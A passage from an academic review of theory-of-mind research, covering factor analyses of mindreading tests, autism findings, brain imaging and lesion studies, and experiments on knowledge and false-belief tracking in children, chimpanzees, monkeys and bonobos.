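In other studies, the number of factors depends a good deal on what goes into the analysis. Montgomery and colleagues found two factors in their five measures. One combined the Strange Stories, higher-order belief and the animations, and they interpret it as the ability to follow a story by attributing mental states to its characters. The other combined the Eyes test with participants' low ratings of their own ability, and they could not interpret it. The story factor's loadings, between 0.62 and 0.69, make it look more coherent than it is. If this factor alone explained the correlation between the Strange Stories and higher-order belief, their loadings of 0.67 and 0.69 would imply a correlation of 0.46, but the observed correlation was 0.27.

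*A new measure of social understanding in adolescents and adults* introduces the Birmingham Advanced Mindreading Stories, which provide the best recent evidence for a single factor. Young people from varied backgrounds helped to write the stories from their own experience, and the story writers, not the researchers, decided which answers were right. The main study tested 2,612 adolescents and adults, with three rounds of testing over nine months. Apperly and colleagues report that all nine stories loaded on one factor and that the differences between people were stable over time. This largely rules out the idea that differences between adults are just noise. But the nine items are all the same kind of story with the same kind of question, so we can't tell from this result whether people who do well on them would also do well on the Eyes test or the director task.

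In *Mindreading quality versus quantity*, 128 adults watched film clips and explained what was going on. The researchers scored each explanation for how well it fitted the events and for how many words it contained about thoughts, wishes and feelings. A one-factor model and a two-factor model fitted almost equally well, and the two factors correlated at 0.75. By contrast, Asgarizadeh, Shoumali and Tahan (2025), in *The common structure of mentalizing*, pooled the items from eight existing measures, tested 947 people over three studies and found ten factors. One of the ten is difficulty controlling emotions and impulses, so "mentalizing" in this study covers much more than working out what other people think.

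Even if researchers settled how many factors there are, they would not know how many parts theory of mind has. Apperly and colleagues point out that a person may need several processes to work out what somebody thinks, but only one of them may limit how well the person does. If the same process limits everyone, a single factor would describe the differences between people, even though each person uses several processes.

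### The order in which children pass the tests

There is more sign of unity in young children. Henry Wellman and David Liu (2004) gave 75 children the sequence of tasks described earlier, from different desires to hidden emotion. Passing or failing five tasks can produce 32 patterns of results, but only six fit a fixed order, in which a child who passes any task also passes all the easier ones. The results of 80% of the children fitted one of these six exactly. The sequence seems to continue in later childhood. Yeung and colleagues report that 79% of children aged seven and a half to eleven and a half could pass the hidden-emotion task. Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues mention in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies* that only 41% of typically developing children in this age range could solve a further task about sarcasm.

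A fixed order means that hardly any child passes a harder task and fails an easier one. We would expect this if the tasks drew on one resource in different amounts, but also if they drew on unrelated abilities that mature at different ages. Nearly every child learns to walk before learning to read, for example, but this doesn't show that walking and reading depend on the same thing.

Wellman reports that children in China, Japan and Singapore pass the tasks in a different order, which also counts against a single resource. If each task needed a fixed amount of one resource, children everywhere would pass them in the same order. Something else must contribute, perhaps what parents talk about, although the translated tasks may differ slightly in difficulty.

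Results from different versions of the false-belief task agree with one another rather better. Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson (2001) combined the results of 178 studies and found that it made little difference whether the story was about a moved object or a box with unexpected contents, or whether the character was a puppet or a real person. This is evidence that the versions are about equally hard, but it doesn't show that the same children pass them. As evidence that they do, Apperly and colleagues cite research in which the number of false-belief tasks a young child passes is fairly stable over time and predicts later social abilities. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list three studies in which false-belief tasks did not correlate significantly with one another, but poor testing is a plausible explanation. Yeung and colleagues describe a case in which children's results changed from one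 occasion to the next when researchers gave the tasks in a non-standard way, whereas the standard procedure gave consistent results.

These tasks are slight variations on the same question, so their agreement doesn't show whether understanding false belief goes with understanding sarcasm or recognising fear. It suggests only that understanding false belief is a single ability, and some researchers doubt even that. *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* summarises an experiment in which Pesch and colleagues tested 85 four- and five-year-olds. The children did worse on true-belief tasks than on the ordinary false-belief task, the reverse of what we would expect if they had just begun to understand belief.

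Pesch and colleagues think that these children reason only about what the character has seen. A child might suppose that Sally will get it wrong because she did not see everything. With two hiding places, getting it wrong means going to the empty one, which is the correct answer in the false-belief story. When the researchers added a third or fourth place, performance dropped, and the children who failed tended to choose a place unrelated to the story more often than the object's real location. This fits the explanation well. The alternative suggestion, that children find the true-belief question so easy that they suspect a trick, would not account for these errors.

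The evidence is as mixed for older children as for adults. Montgomery and colleagues cite a study of 107 children aged seven to thirteen in which scores on the Strange Stories and second-order false belief tasks correlated at 0.06, and another of 466 children in a narrower age range in which these two measures and the Eyes test formed one factor. But the larger study also had two further factors, one for reasoning about ambiguity and one for recognising when someone has broken a social rule.

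### Autism

For many years the best-known argument for a distinct theory-of-mind ability came from autism. When Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave children the Sally story in 1985, only 4 of 20 autistic children passed, compared with 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome, even though the autistic children scored higher on intelligence tests. If autism impaired theory of mind but not general intelligence, the two would presumably depend on different mechanisms. Leslie took this as support for a dedicated theory-of-mind module.

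Gernsbacher and Yergeau reject nearly every step of this argument. Many autistic people pass the tests, and many non-autistic children fail them, including some who are deaf or blind or have specific language impairment. The tests also depend heavily on language, which often develops differently in autism. In some studies, vocabulary alone accounts for nearly three quarters of the variation in false-belief scores.

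Several of the early results have also failed to replicate. In one study, autistic children had particular trouble putting pictures in order when the story depended on what a character believed. They differed from typically developing children by 1.71 standard deviations. When four other teams repeated the experiment, the combined difference was 0.04. For the Strange Stories, the difference was about 1.70 in the original studies and averaged 0.23 in more than a dozen replications. The original samples were very small, often with about 20 autistic participants.

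The groups may still differ. Yeung and colleagues found ten studies in which the Strange Stories distinguished groups as expected and only one in which they did not, although some of these comparisons concerned schizophrenia or age rather than autism. Difficulties with theory of mind clearly also occur outside autism. *Mentalizing impairments across 11 psychiatric conditions* describes them as widespread in psychiatric disorders. In *Mentalizing difficulties are transdiagnostic*, a study of schoolchildren, lower scores were weakly associated with mental-health symptoms in general. The association with symptoms specific to autism was similarly weak, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of associations tested.

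Another objection concerns who decides the right answers. In the Birmingham study, people did better on stories by writers who resembled them, including in autistic traits. Apperly and colleagues regard this as consistent with the "double empathy" account, which holds that autistic people may understand one another well and seem impaired because the non-autistic majority writes and scores the tests. They add that a proper test would need stories written with autistic people. Given these objections, autism is no longer good evidence that the mind has a separate part for theory of mind.

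### False beliefs and false photographs

Brain imaging offers another way to look for such a part, but it needs a control task, because the Sally story's demands on language, memory and self-control will also produce brain activity. In 1990 Deborah Zaitchik devised the false-photograph task, which has the same structure as the Sally story but replaces the outdated belief with an outdated photograph. Someone photographs an object, the object moves, and the child has to say where it is in the photograph.

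Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher (2003) gave adults in a brain scanner short written stories about false beliefs and about outdated photographs. In a typical photograph story, a camera captures an apple on a branch, the wind then blows the apple down, and the participant has to say where the photograph shows it. The right temporoparietal junction, a brain area above and behind the right ear, responded much more strongly to the false-belief stories than to the photograph stories. It also responded little to descriptions of what people looked like, so it was not simply reacting to the presence of a person. Saxe and Kanwisher concluded that the region is involved specifically in reasoning about what other people think.

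There are two main objections to the control task. Josef Perner and others have pointed out that a "false" photograph correctly shows where the apple was when someone took the picture, whereas Sally's belief is about where the marble is now, and is wrong. A signpost that someone has turned the wrong way would be a closer match. The other objection is that the photograph stories are harder. Alejandra Callejas, Gordon Shulman and Maurizio Corbetta (2011) found that people took longer to read them and to answer questions about them. People also made more mistakes about what the photograph showed, especially if they had poor working memory. Since activity in the right temporoparietal junction tends to fall when working memory is under strain, the region might be more active during the belief stories because those stories are easier.

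Callejas and colleagues measured reading times and answers, not brain activity, so they showed only that this explanation is possible. It would not easily account for the region's weak response to simple descriptions of people, which put little strain on memory. The region may nevertheless do something more general than its response to beliefs suggests. Jason Mitchell (2008) found that much the same area also responds when people shift their attention to an unexpected place on a screen.

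Comparing two tasks cannot show whether all theory-of-mind tasks use the same brain regions, so Matthias Schurz and colleagues (2014) combined many imaging studies and sorted them into six types of task, including false-belief stories, the Eyes test, moving shapes and strategic games. All six activated part of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and part of the temporoparietal junction on both sides. Outside these areas, activation differed between tasks. Navarro cites the differences as evidence against a single ability, though the shared areas could be cited as evidence for one. In a later meta-analysis that also included studies of empathy, Schurz and colleagues (2021) found one cluster of tasks mainly about thoughts, another mainly about feelings, and an intermediate group. Montgomery and colleagues note that the animations belong to the intermediate group,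 which might explain why they correlated with the story tests after all.

### Patients with brain damage

Brain imaging can show that a region is active during a task but not that the task depends on it. Christopher Bird and colleagues (2004) studied a woman known as GT, whose stroke had destroyed much of the medial frontal lobes on both sides, including areas that are active in nearly every imaging study of theory of mind. GT had problems with planning and memory but no significant impairment on tests of theory of mind. At least part of the core network must therefore be unnecessary for passing these tests.

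The temporoparietal junction may be more important. Dana Samson, Ian Apperly and colleagues (2004) described three patients with left-sided damage to this region who failed false-belief tasks even when the tasks demanded little language or self-control. This suggested a specific loss of the ability to reason about beliefs, but when the group later used a false-photograph task with similar demands, patients who did badly on one task generally did badly on the other. The damage seems to have affected something both tasks need, such as keeping track of how a person or a picture represents the world.

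Another patient, WBA, had damage mainly to the right frontal lobe and a more selective problem. Samson and colleagues (2005) showed him two kinds of false-belief video. In one, the viewer knows where an object is and has to ignore this to predict what a character will do. In the other, the viewer doesn't know where the object is and sees a woman look inside two boxes and leave. A man then swaps the boxes, and the woman comes back and indicates the one she thinks contains the object. The viewer has to realise that she is mistaken and choose the other box. WBA could usually choose correctly in these videos but nearly always failed when he knew where the object was.

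WBA could evidently work out that somebody had a false belief, but had trouble setting his own knowledge aside. Apperly and colleagues also cite imaging evidence that the two processes depend on different parts of the brain. Without that evidence, the patients show only a single dissociation. WBA passed one kind of task and failed the other, the patients with temporoparietal damage had trouble with both, and nobody showed the reverse of WBA's pattern. This is what we would expect if predicting a mistaken person's behaviour always requires understanding the mistake and sometimes also requires self-control.

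Researchers have also tried to separate understanding thoughts from understanding feelings. *Measuring Mindreading* describes the two as dissociable in the brain but also cites a source that disagrees. Simone Shamay-Tsoory and Judith Aharon-Peretz (2007) found that patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex had more trouble judging what a cartoon character felt about something than what the character was thinking about. Patients with more extensive frontal damage had trouble with both. As with WBA, judging feelings may be harder because it requires everything that judging thoughts does, plus something more. Ruling this out would require finding patients who can judge feelings but not thoughts.

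## Primates that track knowledge but not false belief

Premack and Woodruff never found out whether Sarah attributed knowledge to people, and for about twenty years most experiments suggested that chimpanzees do not. In one, by Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy (1996), young chimpanzees begged for food from a person even when he wore a blindfold or had a bucket over his head. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello suspected that such experiments were poorly suited to chimpanzees, because almost all of them required communication with a helpful human, whereas many of the promising reports from fieldworkers were about chimpanzees competing with one another.

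In a 2001 study, a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for a piece of food behind a barrier. The subordinate went for the food if the dominant had not seen it hidden, and otherwise stayed away. But it behaved the same way whether the dominant had seen nothing or had seen the food go behind one barrier and then missed its move to another. Chimpanzees seemed to distinguish between rivals that knew where the food was and rivals that did not, but not between ignorant rivals and mistaken ones.

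### A game with three cups

In *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) tested knowledge and false belief with the same equipment. Two chimpanzees, a subject and a competitor, faced each other across a table with three upturned cups on a sliding tray. In the knowledge game, the experimenter put a piece of food under each of two cups while the subject watched. The competitor saw only one piece being hidden. The competitor then chose a cup, out of the subject's sight, and the tray slid across for the subject's turn.

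If the competitor chooses first, a subject who takes account of what the competitor saw should expect that piece to be gone and go for the other one. If the subject chooses first, both pieces are still there and what the competitor saw doesn't matter. This comparison helps rule out a simpler explanation, that chimpanzees avoid any food they have seen a rival look at, because that habit should affect their choices whoever goes first.

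The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the piece the competitor had not seen, excluding choices of the empty cup. A value of 50% means no preference.

| Group | Subject chose first | Subject chose second |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 50% | 59% |
| Six-year-olds | 40% | 76% |
| Adults | 37% | 84% |

The chimpanzees changed their choices in the right direction, though not by much. Eight of the ten picked the right cup the first time they chose second, so they probably did not learn the answer during the game. Kaminski and colleagues point out that the game is demanding, since the chimpanzees had to remember where both pieces were and resist reaching for the one the competitor had seen. When the adults went first, they planned ahead by taking the piece the competitor knew about and leaving the other for their next turn. The children learned to do this, but the chimpanzees did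 not.

The false-belief game used one good piece of food, some banana, and a less attractive piece of apple that the subject could always take instead. Both chimpanzees saw the banana go under a cup. The experimenter then lifted it out and either put it back or moved it to another cup, and the competitor either saw this or did not. The competitor always chose first. If competitors look where they think the banana is, this is what the subject should find:

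| What the experimenter did | Competitor watched | Competitor did not watch |
|---|---|---|
| Put the banana back | Banana gone | Banana gone |
| Moved the banana | Banana gone | Banana still there |

The subject should therefore try for the banana only if the experimenter moved it while the competitor could not see. The eight chimpanzees tried for it more often when the competitor had not watched, but it made no difference whether the banana had moved. In contrast, a group of 20 six-year-olds playing for toys tried for the good toy more often when it had moved unseen by the competitor than when it had gone back unseen under the same cup.

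Kaminski and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees understand knowledge and ignorance but show no sign of understanding false belief. The false-belief conclusion is less certain because it rests on finding no difference in eight animals. The children showed a modest difference, and a sample of eight chimpanzees would usually be too small to detect an equally consistent one.

The researchers also tested twenty three-year-olds, hoping they would behave like the chimpanzees. But the children ignored what the competitor had seen and mostly took the safe option. They tried for the good toy slightly more often when it had gone back under the same cup, perhaps because they otherwise had trouble remembering where it was. So although young children generally understand ignorance before false belief, no group of children in this game showed the chimpanzees' pattern of understanding ignorance but not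 false belief.

### Looking times in rhesus monkeys

Laurie Santos and her colleagues study free-ranging rhesus monkeys on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico. They use a gaze measure, a test scored by where or how long a subject looks rather than by a verbal answer or choice. Monkeys tend to look longer at events they did not expect.

Yale Scientific's *Monkeys and Beliefs* describes an experiment that the group published in 2011, with Drew Marticorena as first author. A monkey watched a person watch a plastic lemon roll into one of two boxes. The monkey looked longer if the person then searched the wrong box than if she searched the right one. In the false-belief version, a screen blocked her view while the lemon rolled into the other box. The screen then dropped and she reached into one of the boxes. A monkey that understood her mistake should have been surprised to see her reach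 for the lemon's real location, but the monkeys looked equally long whichever box she chose.

Alia Martin and Santos (2014) tested for a less deliberate kind of belief tracking, in which a person's belief about an apple's location would affect where the monkeys themselves expected the apple to be. Some researchers had reported this effect in human infants. The monkeys' own information affected how long they looked, but the person's belief did not.

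Unlike young children who fail the Sally story, the monkeys in the lemon experiment did not seem to expect the person to go to the object's real location either. Their equal looking could mean that they thought both boxes were possible or that they had no expectation.

### Ignorance, or no awareness relation

The usual account of these results is that primates represent other individuals as knowledgeable or ignorant. In 2016 Martin and Santos proposed a simpler account, in which a primate forms an "awareness relation", a link between another individual and a piece of information that the primate itself takes to be true. The link is either on or off. If the lemon moves while the person cannot see it, the link switches off. The monkey does not then represent the person as ignorant or mistaken, and has nothing to base a prediction on.

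Most earlier experiments cannot distinguish between these accounts, because animals could pass them by responding to rivals that know something. A chimpanzee can avoid food its rival knows about without having a concept of ignorance. But one result from the cup game is hard to explain on the usual account. When the experimenter lifted the banana and put it back, a competitor who had not watched still knew where it was, yet the chimpanzees behaved as if the competitor did not know.

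Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019), in *Do non-human primates really represent others’ ignorance?*, tested this pattern directly in monkeys. A person watched a plastic fruit go into one of two boxes, then a screen blocked their view. For some monkeys, the fruit then came out of its box and went straight back in, while for others, the box opened and closed around the stationary fruit. Either way, the person was still right about where the fruit was, so a monkey that attributed knowledge to them should have been surprised if they reached into the wrong box. On the awareness account, moving the fruit should break the link, but moving the box should not.

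Each monkey saw only one version. The experimenters used 144 monkeys the first time and 199 the second, when they also reversed the directions of movement. The figures are average looking times in seconds:

| Experiment | What moved | Reach into wrong box | Reach into right box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fruit | 3.54 | 3.64 |
| 1 | Box | 3.19 | 2.32 |
| 2 | Fruit | 3.63 | 3.62 |
| 2 | Box | 3.65 | 2.36 |

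The monkeys expected a correct reach only if the fruit had stayed still. The difference between the two conditions was not itself statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.32) and was barely significant in the second (p = 0.04). Still, the second experiment closely replicated the pattern with different fruit and more monkeys.

The result is weaker evidence against the idea that monkeys attribute knowledge than it first appears. The philosopher Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that someone can have a true belief and good reasons for it but still lack knowledge. The person behind the screen might be such a case, because the fruit could easily have ended up somewhere else without her knowing. Horschler and colleagues mention the resemblance. If monkeys have something like our concept of knowledge, they might be right to stop applying it here. But an adult who decided that the person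 no longer knew where the fruit was would still expect her to reach into the correct box, because she believes it is there. So even if monkeys do attribute knowledge, they do not seem to use a person's belief to predict where she will reach when they think she lacks knowledge.

Human children sometimes have similar trouble. Horschler and colleagues describe experiments in which someone takes an object out of its box, considers another box and then puts it back while its owner is away. Children aged four to six often fail to predict that the owner will look in the original box, although younger and older children succeed. A suspected trick might explain the children's failures, but it would not easily explain the monkeys' results, because the monkeys had no more reason to suspect a trick when the fruit moved than when the box did.

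Royka, Horschler and colleagues, in *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*, then asked whether monkeys have no expectation about where a mistaken person will search or merely think that she might search either box. They added a third box, behind a wall, that the apple never entered. A monkey that thought the person might search either of the other two boxes should have been surprised, and so looked longer, when she reached into the third. The monkeys looked no longer at this reach than at the others. In a second study, the person looked into the third box beforehand and saw that it was empty, and the monkeys still did not look longer. In a third study, the person saw all of the apple's movements, and the monkeys did look longer when she reached into either wrong box.

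This is good evidence that the monkeys had no expectation. The third study also removed the screen that had blocked the person's view, so the screen alone might have confused them. That seems unlikely, because the monkeys in the earlier experiment coped well with a screen as long as only the box moved.

The second study also suggests that monkeys lose track of more than the one thing the person is out of date about. The person had seen that the third box was empty, and nothing happened to that box afterwards. Royka and colleagues think that once a monkey notices that someone's information is out of date, it may stop attributing any knowledge of the scene to that person.

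### Bonobos with an ignorant partner

An animal that can represent another's ignorance should be able to act on it. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) gave three male bonobos the chance to help a human partner find food, which the bonobos then got to eat. A second experimenter hid the food under one of three cups while the bonobo watched. The partner sat behind a barrier that was either solid or had a window through which he could see where the food went. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and for ten seconds the partner looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. He did this in both conditions, so the bonobo had only the barrier to judge whether he knew.

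Each bonobo had 24 trials with a knowledgeable partner and 24 with an ignorant one. The odds that a bonobo would point were about 3.4 times as high when the partner was ignorant (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 8.3). The bonobos also pointed sooner, although this partly repeats the first result, because a trial without pointing counted as the maximum time. When they pointed, they usually chose the right cup.

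Townrow and Krupenye regard this as evidence against awareness relations, because a bonobo that represents nothing about an ignorant partner would have no reason to point more for him. But bonobos might point by default and stop when they notice that their partner is already aware of the food. The researchers reply that the bonobos rarely pointed in the practice trials, so pointing was not their default. However, the partner had also watched the food being hidden in those trials, so this explanation predicts little pointing there too. In a control experiment, one bonobo, Nyota, pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody was there, so he was not simply reaching for the food. He could still have been pointing by default whenever he had a partner.

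It is hard to see what would settle this, since an animal that points unless its partner is aware will behave much like one that points because its partner is ignorant. Catherine Crockford and colleagues (2012) found some support for the second explanation in wild chimpanzees, which gave more warning calls about a snake when nearby group members did not know about it. Excitement or the others' behaviour might also have contributed to the calling.

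The two accounts may also be right about different species, because the best evidence for awareness relations comes from monkeys. It is unclear how typical these three bonobos are. One of them, Kanzi, had learned to communicate with people using a keyboard of symbols.

At most, the bonobos understood that their partner was ignorant, not that he could hold a false belief. Townrow and Krupenye suggest that the bonobos held in mind both the real situation and their partner's conflicting view of it. But an ignorant partner has no view about where the food is, and a bonobo needs to notice only that he lacks this knowledge.

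### The argument that knowledge comes before belief

Knowing is a factive mental state, one that can only be held towards something true. If the marble is in the box, Sally can believe that it is in the basket, but she can't know it. Many philosophers have thought that knowledge is belief that is true and justified, and that perhaps meets some further condition. This view naturally suggests that people attribute knowledge by attributing a belief and then checking that it meets the extra conditions.

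Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge before Belief*, argue that the ability to attribute knowledge is more basic than the ability to attribute belief and does not depend on it. The argument starts from a prediction that Antilici, in *Knowledge First*, finds in a footnote by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. If the concept of belief is part of the concept of knowledge, children should acquire the concept of belief first. More generally, nobody should be able to attribute knowledge without being able to attribute belief.

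Nonhuman primates seem to break this rule, since they track what others have seen but fail most tests of false belief. They challenge this theory much as the patient KF challenged the old theory of memory, although KF was human. Young children break the rule too. The two-year-olds who adjusted to a parent's ignorance were well below the age at which children pass the Sally story.

*Knowledge before belief ascription?* (Rakoczy and Proft, 2022) cites an experiment by Phillips and colleagues in which human adults judged what someone knows more quickly than what someone believes. This counts against the view that people normally attribute knowledge by first attributing belief, because judgments about knowledge should then take at least as long. It does not show that the two kinds of judgment come from separate mechanisms, since a single mechanism might take longer to judge belief if it has to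 check for a mistake.

If the argument works, it divides human theory of mind into an early, quick ability to track what others know and a later, slower ability to represent what they believe. The second ability might still depend on the first. In that case we would not expect to find anyone who can attribute beliefs but not knowledge, so we would see only a single dissociation.

The developmental evidence is mixed. In *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief*, Sobel (2021) accepts that the arguments are sound but points out that they do not address numerous cases in which children seem to understand belief before knowledge. An apparent example is the sequence Wellman describes for North American and European preschoolers, in which children understand that beliefs can differ before they understand ignorance.

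Phillips and his colleagues could reply that the task about different beliefs is unusually easy. The experimenter tells the child where the character thinks the object is, and the child doesn't know where it really is, so the child doesn't have to work out a belief or set aside a known fact. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim that children understand knowledge before belief. The narrower claim is that they understand ignorance before *false* belief, which seems to be true of children everywhere.

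### Two kinds of knowledge

Rakoczy and Proft agree that something factive comes first but doubt that it is knowledge in the full sense. Knowledge in the full sense is "aspectual", meaning that it depends on how a person thinks of something as well as on what the person has seen. For example, if Eve sees Clark Kent go into a house, she knows that Superman is in the house only if she knows that Clark Kent is Superman.

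An animal or a young child might keep track of what Eve has seen without understanding this. It would register a connection between Eve and the man in the house, and the connection would be the same whatever she called him. Like the full kind of knowledge, this basic kind applies only to facts, can come from any of the senses, and allows an individual to recognise that someone else knows something the individual does not. According to Rakoczy and Proft, awareness relations are one of several proposals about what this basic kind is.

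They cite research in which children began to pass both tasks about aspects and false-belief tasks at about four, and results on the two kinds of task were strongly correlated. This evidence suggests that children first acquire a simple way of tracking what others have witnessed, and later come to understand belief and full knowledge together, rather than understanding full knowledge before belief.

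This proposal still divides theory of mind in two, but at a different point. It also makes the later part more unified than Phillips and his colleagues suggest, because understanding Sally's mistake and understanding what Eve knows about Superman would depend on the same new ability.

The two accounts make different predictions about adults. If adults still have the basic ability and rely on it when they are in a hurry, they should be quicker to judge knowledge than belief only when aspects do not matter. They should lose this advantage when asked whether Eve knows that Superman is in the house. If they have to answer very quickly, they should also tend to confuse this question with whether she knows that Clark Kent is there. Rakoczy and Proft propose testing these predictions but report no results. Without such results, their proposal is a good explanation of how children develop, but it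 leaves open whether adults have one way of attributing knowledge or two.

### Whether false belief is simply harder

All of these findings are single dissociations in the same direction. Animals and young children pass tests of knowledge and fail tests of false belief, and nobody has found an animal that does the reverse. One ability could produce this pattern if tracking false beliefs required more of it than tracking knowledge, as with the patient who had 45 units left.

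The cup game uses the same cups and the same kind of rival throughout, which controls for many of the obvious differences. But to answer the false-belief question, the subject must combine two facts, whether the competitor watched and whether the banana moved, while showing a grasp of ignorance takes only the first. The chimpanzees responded only to whether the competitor watched, the three-year-olds only to whether the toy moved, and the six-year-olds combined the two. An animal that could use only one of these facts at a time would behave like the chimpanzees, even if it had some concept of belief.

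One possibility Kaminski and colleagues consider is that chimpanzees understand false beliefs but find it hard to set aside what they know to be true. This is plausible because chimpanzees have less self-control than young children, but it does not fit the results from monkeys. If their own knowledge were getting in the way, monkeys should expect a mistaken person to reach for the fruit's real location, and they don't. They also fail when the fruit moves out of the box and back in, even though the person's belief then matches their own, so they have nothing to set aside.

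The evidence about apes is more mixed. Horschler and colleagues discuss two experiments in which apes did worse than chance on false-belief tasks, as if they expected the person to be right. Horschler's team thinks the apes were following misleading cues, such as a competitor straining to reach a particular container. In eye-tracking experiments, apes have also looked towards the place where a mistaken person was about to search, so the apes' choices may underestimate their understanding.

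Language could also explain why chimpanzees track knowledge but not false belief. Kaminski and colleagues note that deaf children who do not learn sign language in the usual way pass false-belief tasks much later than other children, and that training in certain kinds of conversation helps children pass earlier. If children need years of conversation to understand false belief, it would not be surprising that chimpanzees fail to understand it. The split would then reflect what it takes to learn about belief, and would not necessarily mean that a separate mechanism handles belief.

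Researchers can also make the knowledge task harder. *Knowledge First, Belief Later?* reports a test of 50 children aged four and five, designed to make attributing knowledge as demanding as attributing false belief. For example, the children had to recognise that someone else knew something they themselves did not, and to revise their view of what they and the other person had known earlier. They did well, which is some evidence that the ease of knowledge tasks is not the only reason children pass them. But many children of this age can already pass the Sally story, so the test would be more informative with three-year-olds, most of whom cannot.

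## Different results from gaze and from choice in infants and apes

Until about twenty years ago, most psychologists thought that children begin to understand false belief at around four. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon challenged this by measuring 15-month-olds' gaze. The infants watched an actor leave a toy in one of two hiding places, and in the false-belief version the toy moved to the other place while she could not see it. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* notes that the infants looked for less time when the actor searched where she had left the toy than when she searched where it really was. If infants look longer at what surprises them, these infants expected her to act on her false belief.

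Three-year-olds usually fail the Sally story, although they are more than twice as old as the 15-month-olds. A 15-month-old can't answer the story's spoken question, so the comparison is between children of different ages. But Wendy Clements and Josef Perner had already reported the same split within individual children in 1994, when some children looked towards the right place while giving the wrong answer.

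Onishi and Baillargeon measured surprise after the actor had searched. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra (2007) instead recorded where two-year-olds looked just before an actor reached for something, a method called anticipatory looking. The children tended to look towards where the actor wrongly believed the object was. Because the method needs no words, it also suits apes.

### Where apes look

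In 2016 Krupenye, Kano and colleagues reported two experiments with chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*. The apes watched short videos of a man in conflict with "King Kong", a person in an ape costume, while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze. In one experiment Kong hid in one of two haystacks, and in the other he stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. Each ape first saw two videos in which the man saw Kong hide himself or the stone and then went to the right place.

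In the test video, Kong or the stone moved from one hiding place to the other and then left the scene. The man never saw the departure, and in the version shown to half of the apes, he also missed the move. He then returned and approached midway between the two hiding places for four and a half seconds, and the researchers noted which place the ape looked at first.

Because the object is no longer in either place, an ape cannot pass by looking at its real location. Assuming that an ignorant man will get it wrong would not help either, because he would be wrong whichever place he chose. The two versions also rule out simple habits. An ape that always looked at the last place the object occupied would pass when the man saw the move but fail when he missed it, because he should then go to the first place.

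| Hiding places | Did the man see the move? | First looked where he last saw the object | First looked at the other place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | Yes | 10 | 4 |
| Haystacks | No | 10 | 6 |
| Boxes | Yes | 8 | 2 |
| Boxes | No | 9 | 3 |

Of the 40 apes in the haystack experiment, 30 looked at either haystack, and 20 of these looked first at the correct one, which could be chance (p = 0.098). The result was clearer in the box experiment, where 17 of 22 first looks were correct (p = 0.016), and in a combined analysis of the 29 apes that took part in both experiments (p = 0.001). Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, notes that the samples may have been too small to reveal differences between species or between versions, although the observed differences were small.

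Chimpanzees had shown no sign of understanding false belief in the competitive cup game, so apes, like infants, seemed to do better on tests that measured gaze than on tests that required a choice.

### Behaviour rules and submentalizing

An ape could pass both experiments by following a rule that people search for things where they last saw them. The rule could be learned or innate, and following it requires no concept of belief. Perner and Ted Ruffman raised the same objection to the infant findings in 2005. Krupenye and his colleagues concede that the objection applies in principle to every false-belief task in which an object changes place.

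In 1998, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed testing such explanations by giving an animal its own experience of whether something blocks the view, then finding out whether it uses this experience to judge what somebody else can see. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) did this with two white cloth barriers that looked identical from a distance. One was opaque, but an ape standing close to the other could see through it. Each of 47 apes spent several minutes with one of the barriers while an experimenter held food and other objects behind it.

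All the apes then watched the same video. The man saw Kong hide an object in a box, then went behind the barrier. While he was there, Kong moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The man came back and reached between the boxes for six seconds. Apes that knew the barrier was opaque should have expected him to try the original box. Apes that knew it was see-through should have had no expectation about which box he would try, since he would have seen Kong take the object away.

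The researchers scored looking time as follows:

score = (time on original box − time on other box) / (time on both boxes).

An ape that looked at the original box for three seconds and the other for one would score 0.5, and an ape that looked at both equally would score zero. Scores were higher in the opaque group than in the see-through group (p = 0.033), and only the opaque group scored reliably above zero. However, 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box, and the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first (p = 0.46). Kano and his colleagues suggest that six seconds of looking gives apes more time to form an expectation than a first look does. This is plausible, and looking times had also favoured the correct box in the 2016 experiment, but the result would be more convincing if both measures had been positive.

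The original rule cannot easily explain the difference between the groups, because the man did the same things in both. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that apes could be using an amended rule, that people search where they last had a clear line of sight to the object, and could learn from experience which barriers block that line. This rule is quite sophisticated, since an ape has to apply what it learned about its own view to somebody else's. But the barrier test is better evidence that apes understand seeing than that they understand belief. An ape that knows what the man saw could still predict his search from where he last saw the object, without representing him as mistaken.

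Heyes offers a different explanation for the 2016 results, submentalizing, in which general processes such as memory and attention produce looks that happen to match a person's beliefs. The man in the box experiment wore a bright green shirt. When the shirt reappeared, it might have reminded the apes of where the stone had been when they last saw the shirt and drawn their eyes to that box, even if they had no expectation about what the man would do.

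Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tested this in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017) by replacing the man with a green semicircle and Kong with a grey triangle. If a green shape is enough to prompt the memory, apes should look at the same box as before. Only 22 of 43 apes looked at either box, and 14 of them looked first at the one that had held the stone when the semicircle was last there. This is not significantly more than half (p = 0.28), whereas in the original experiment the figure was 17 of 22. The researchers conclude that submentalizing cannot explain the original result. But the difference between 14 and 17 out of 22 could be chance, so the experiment does not rule out that memory cues contributed.

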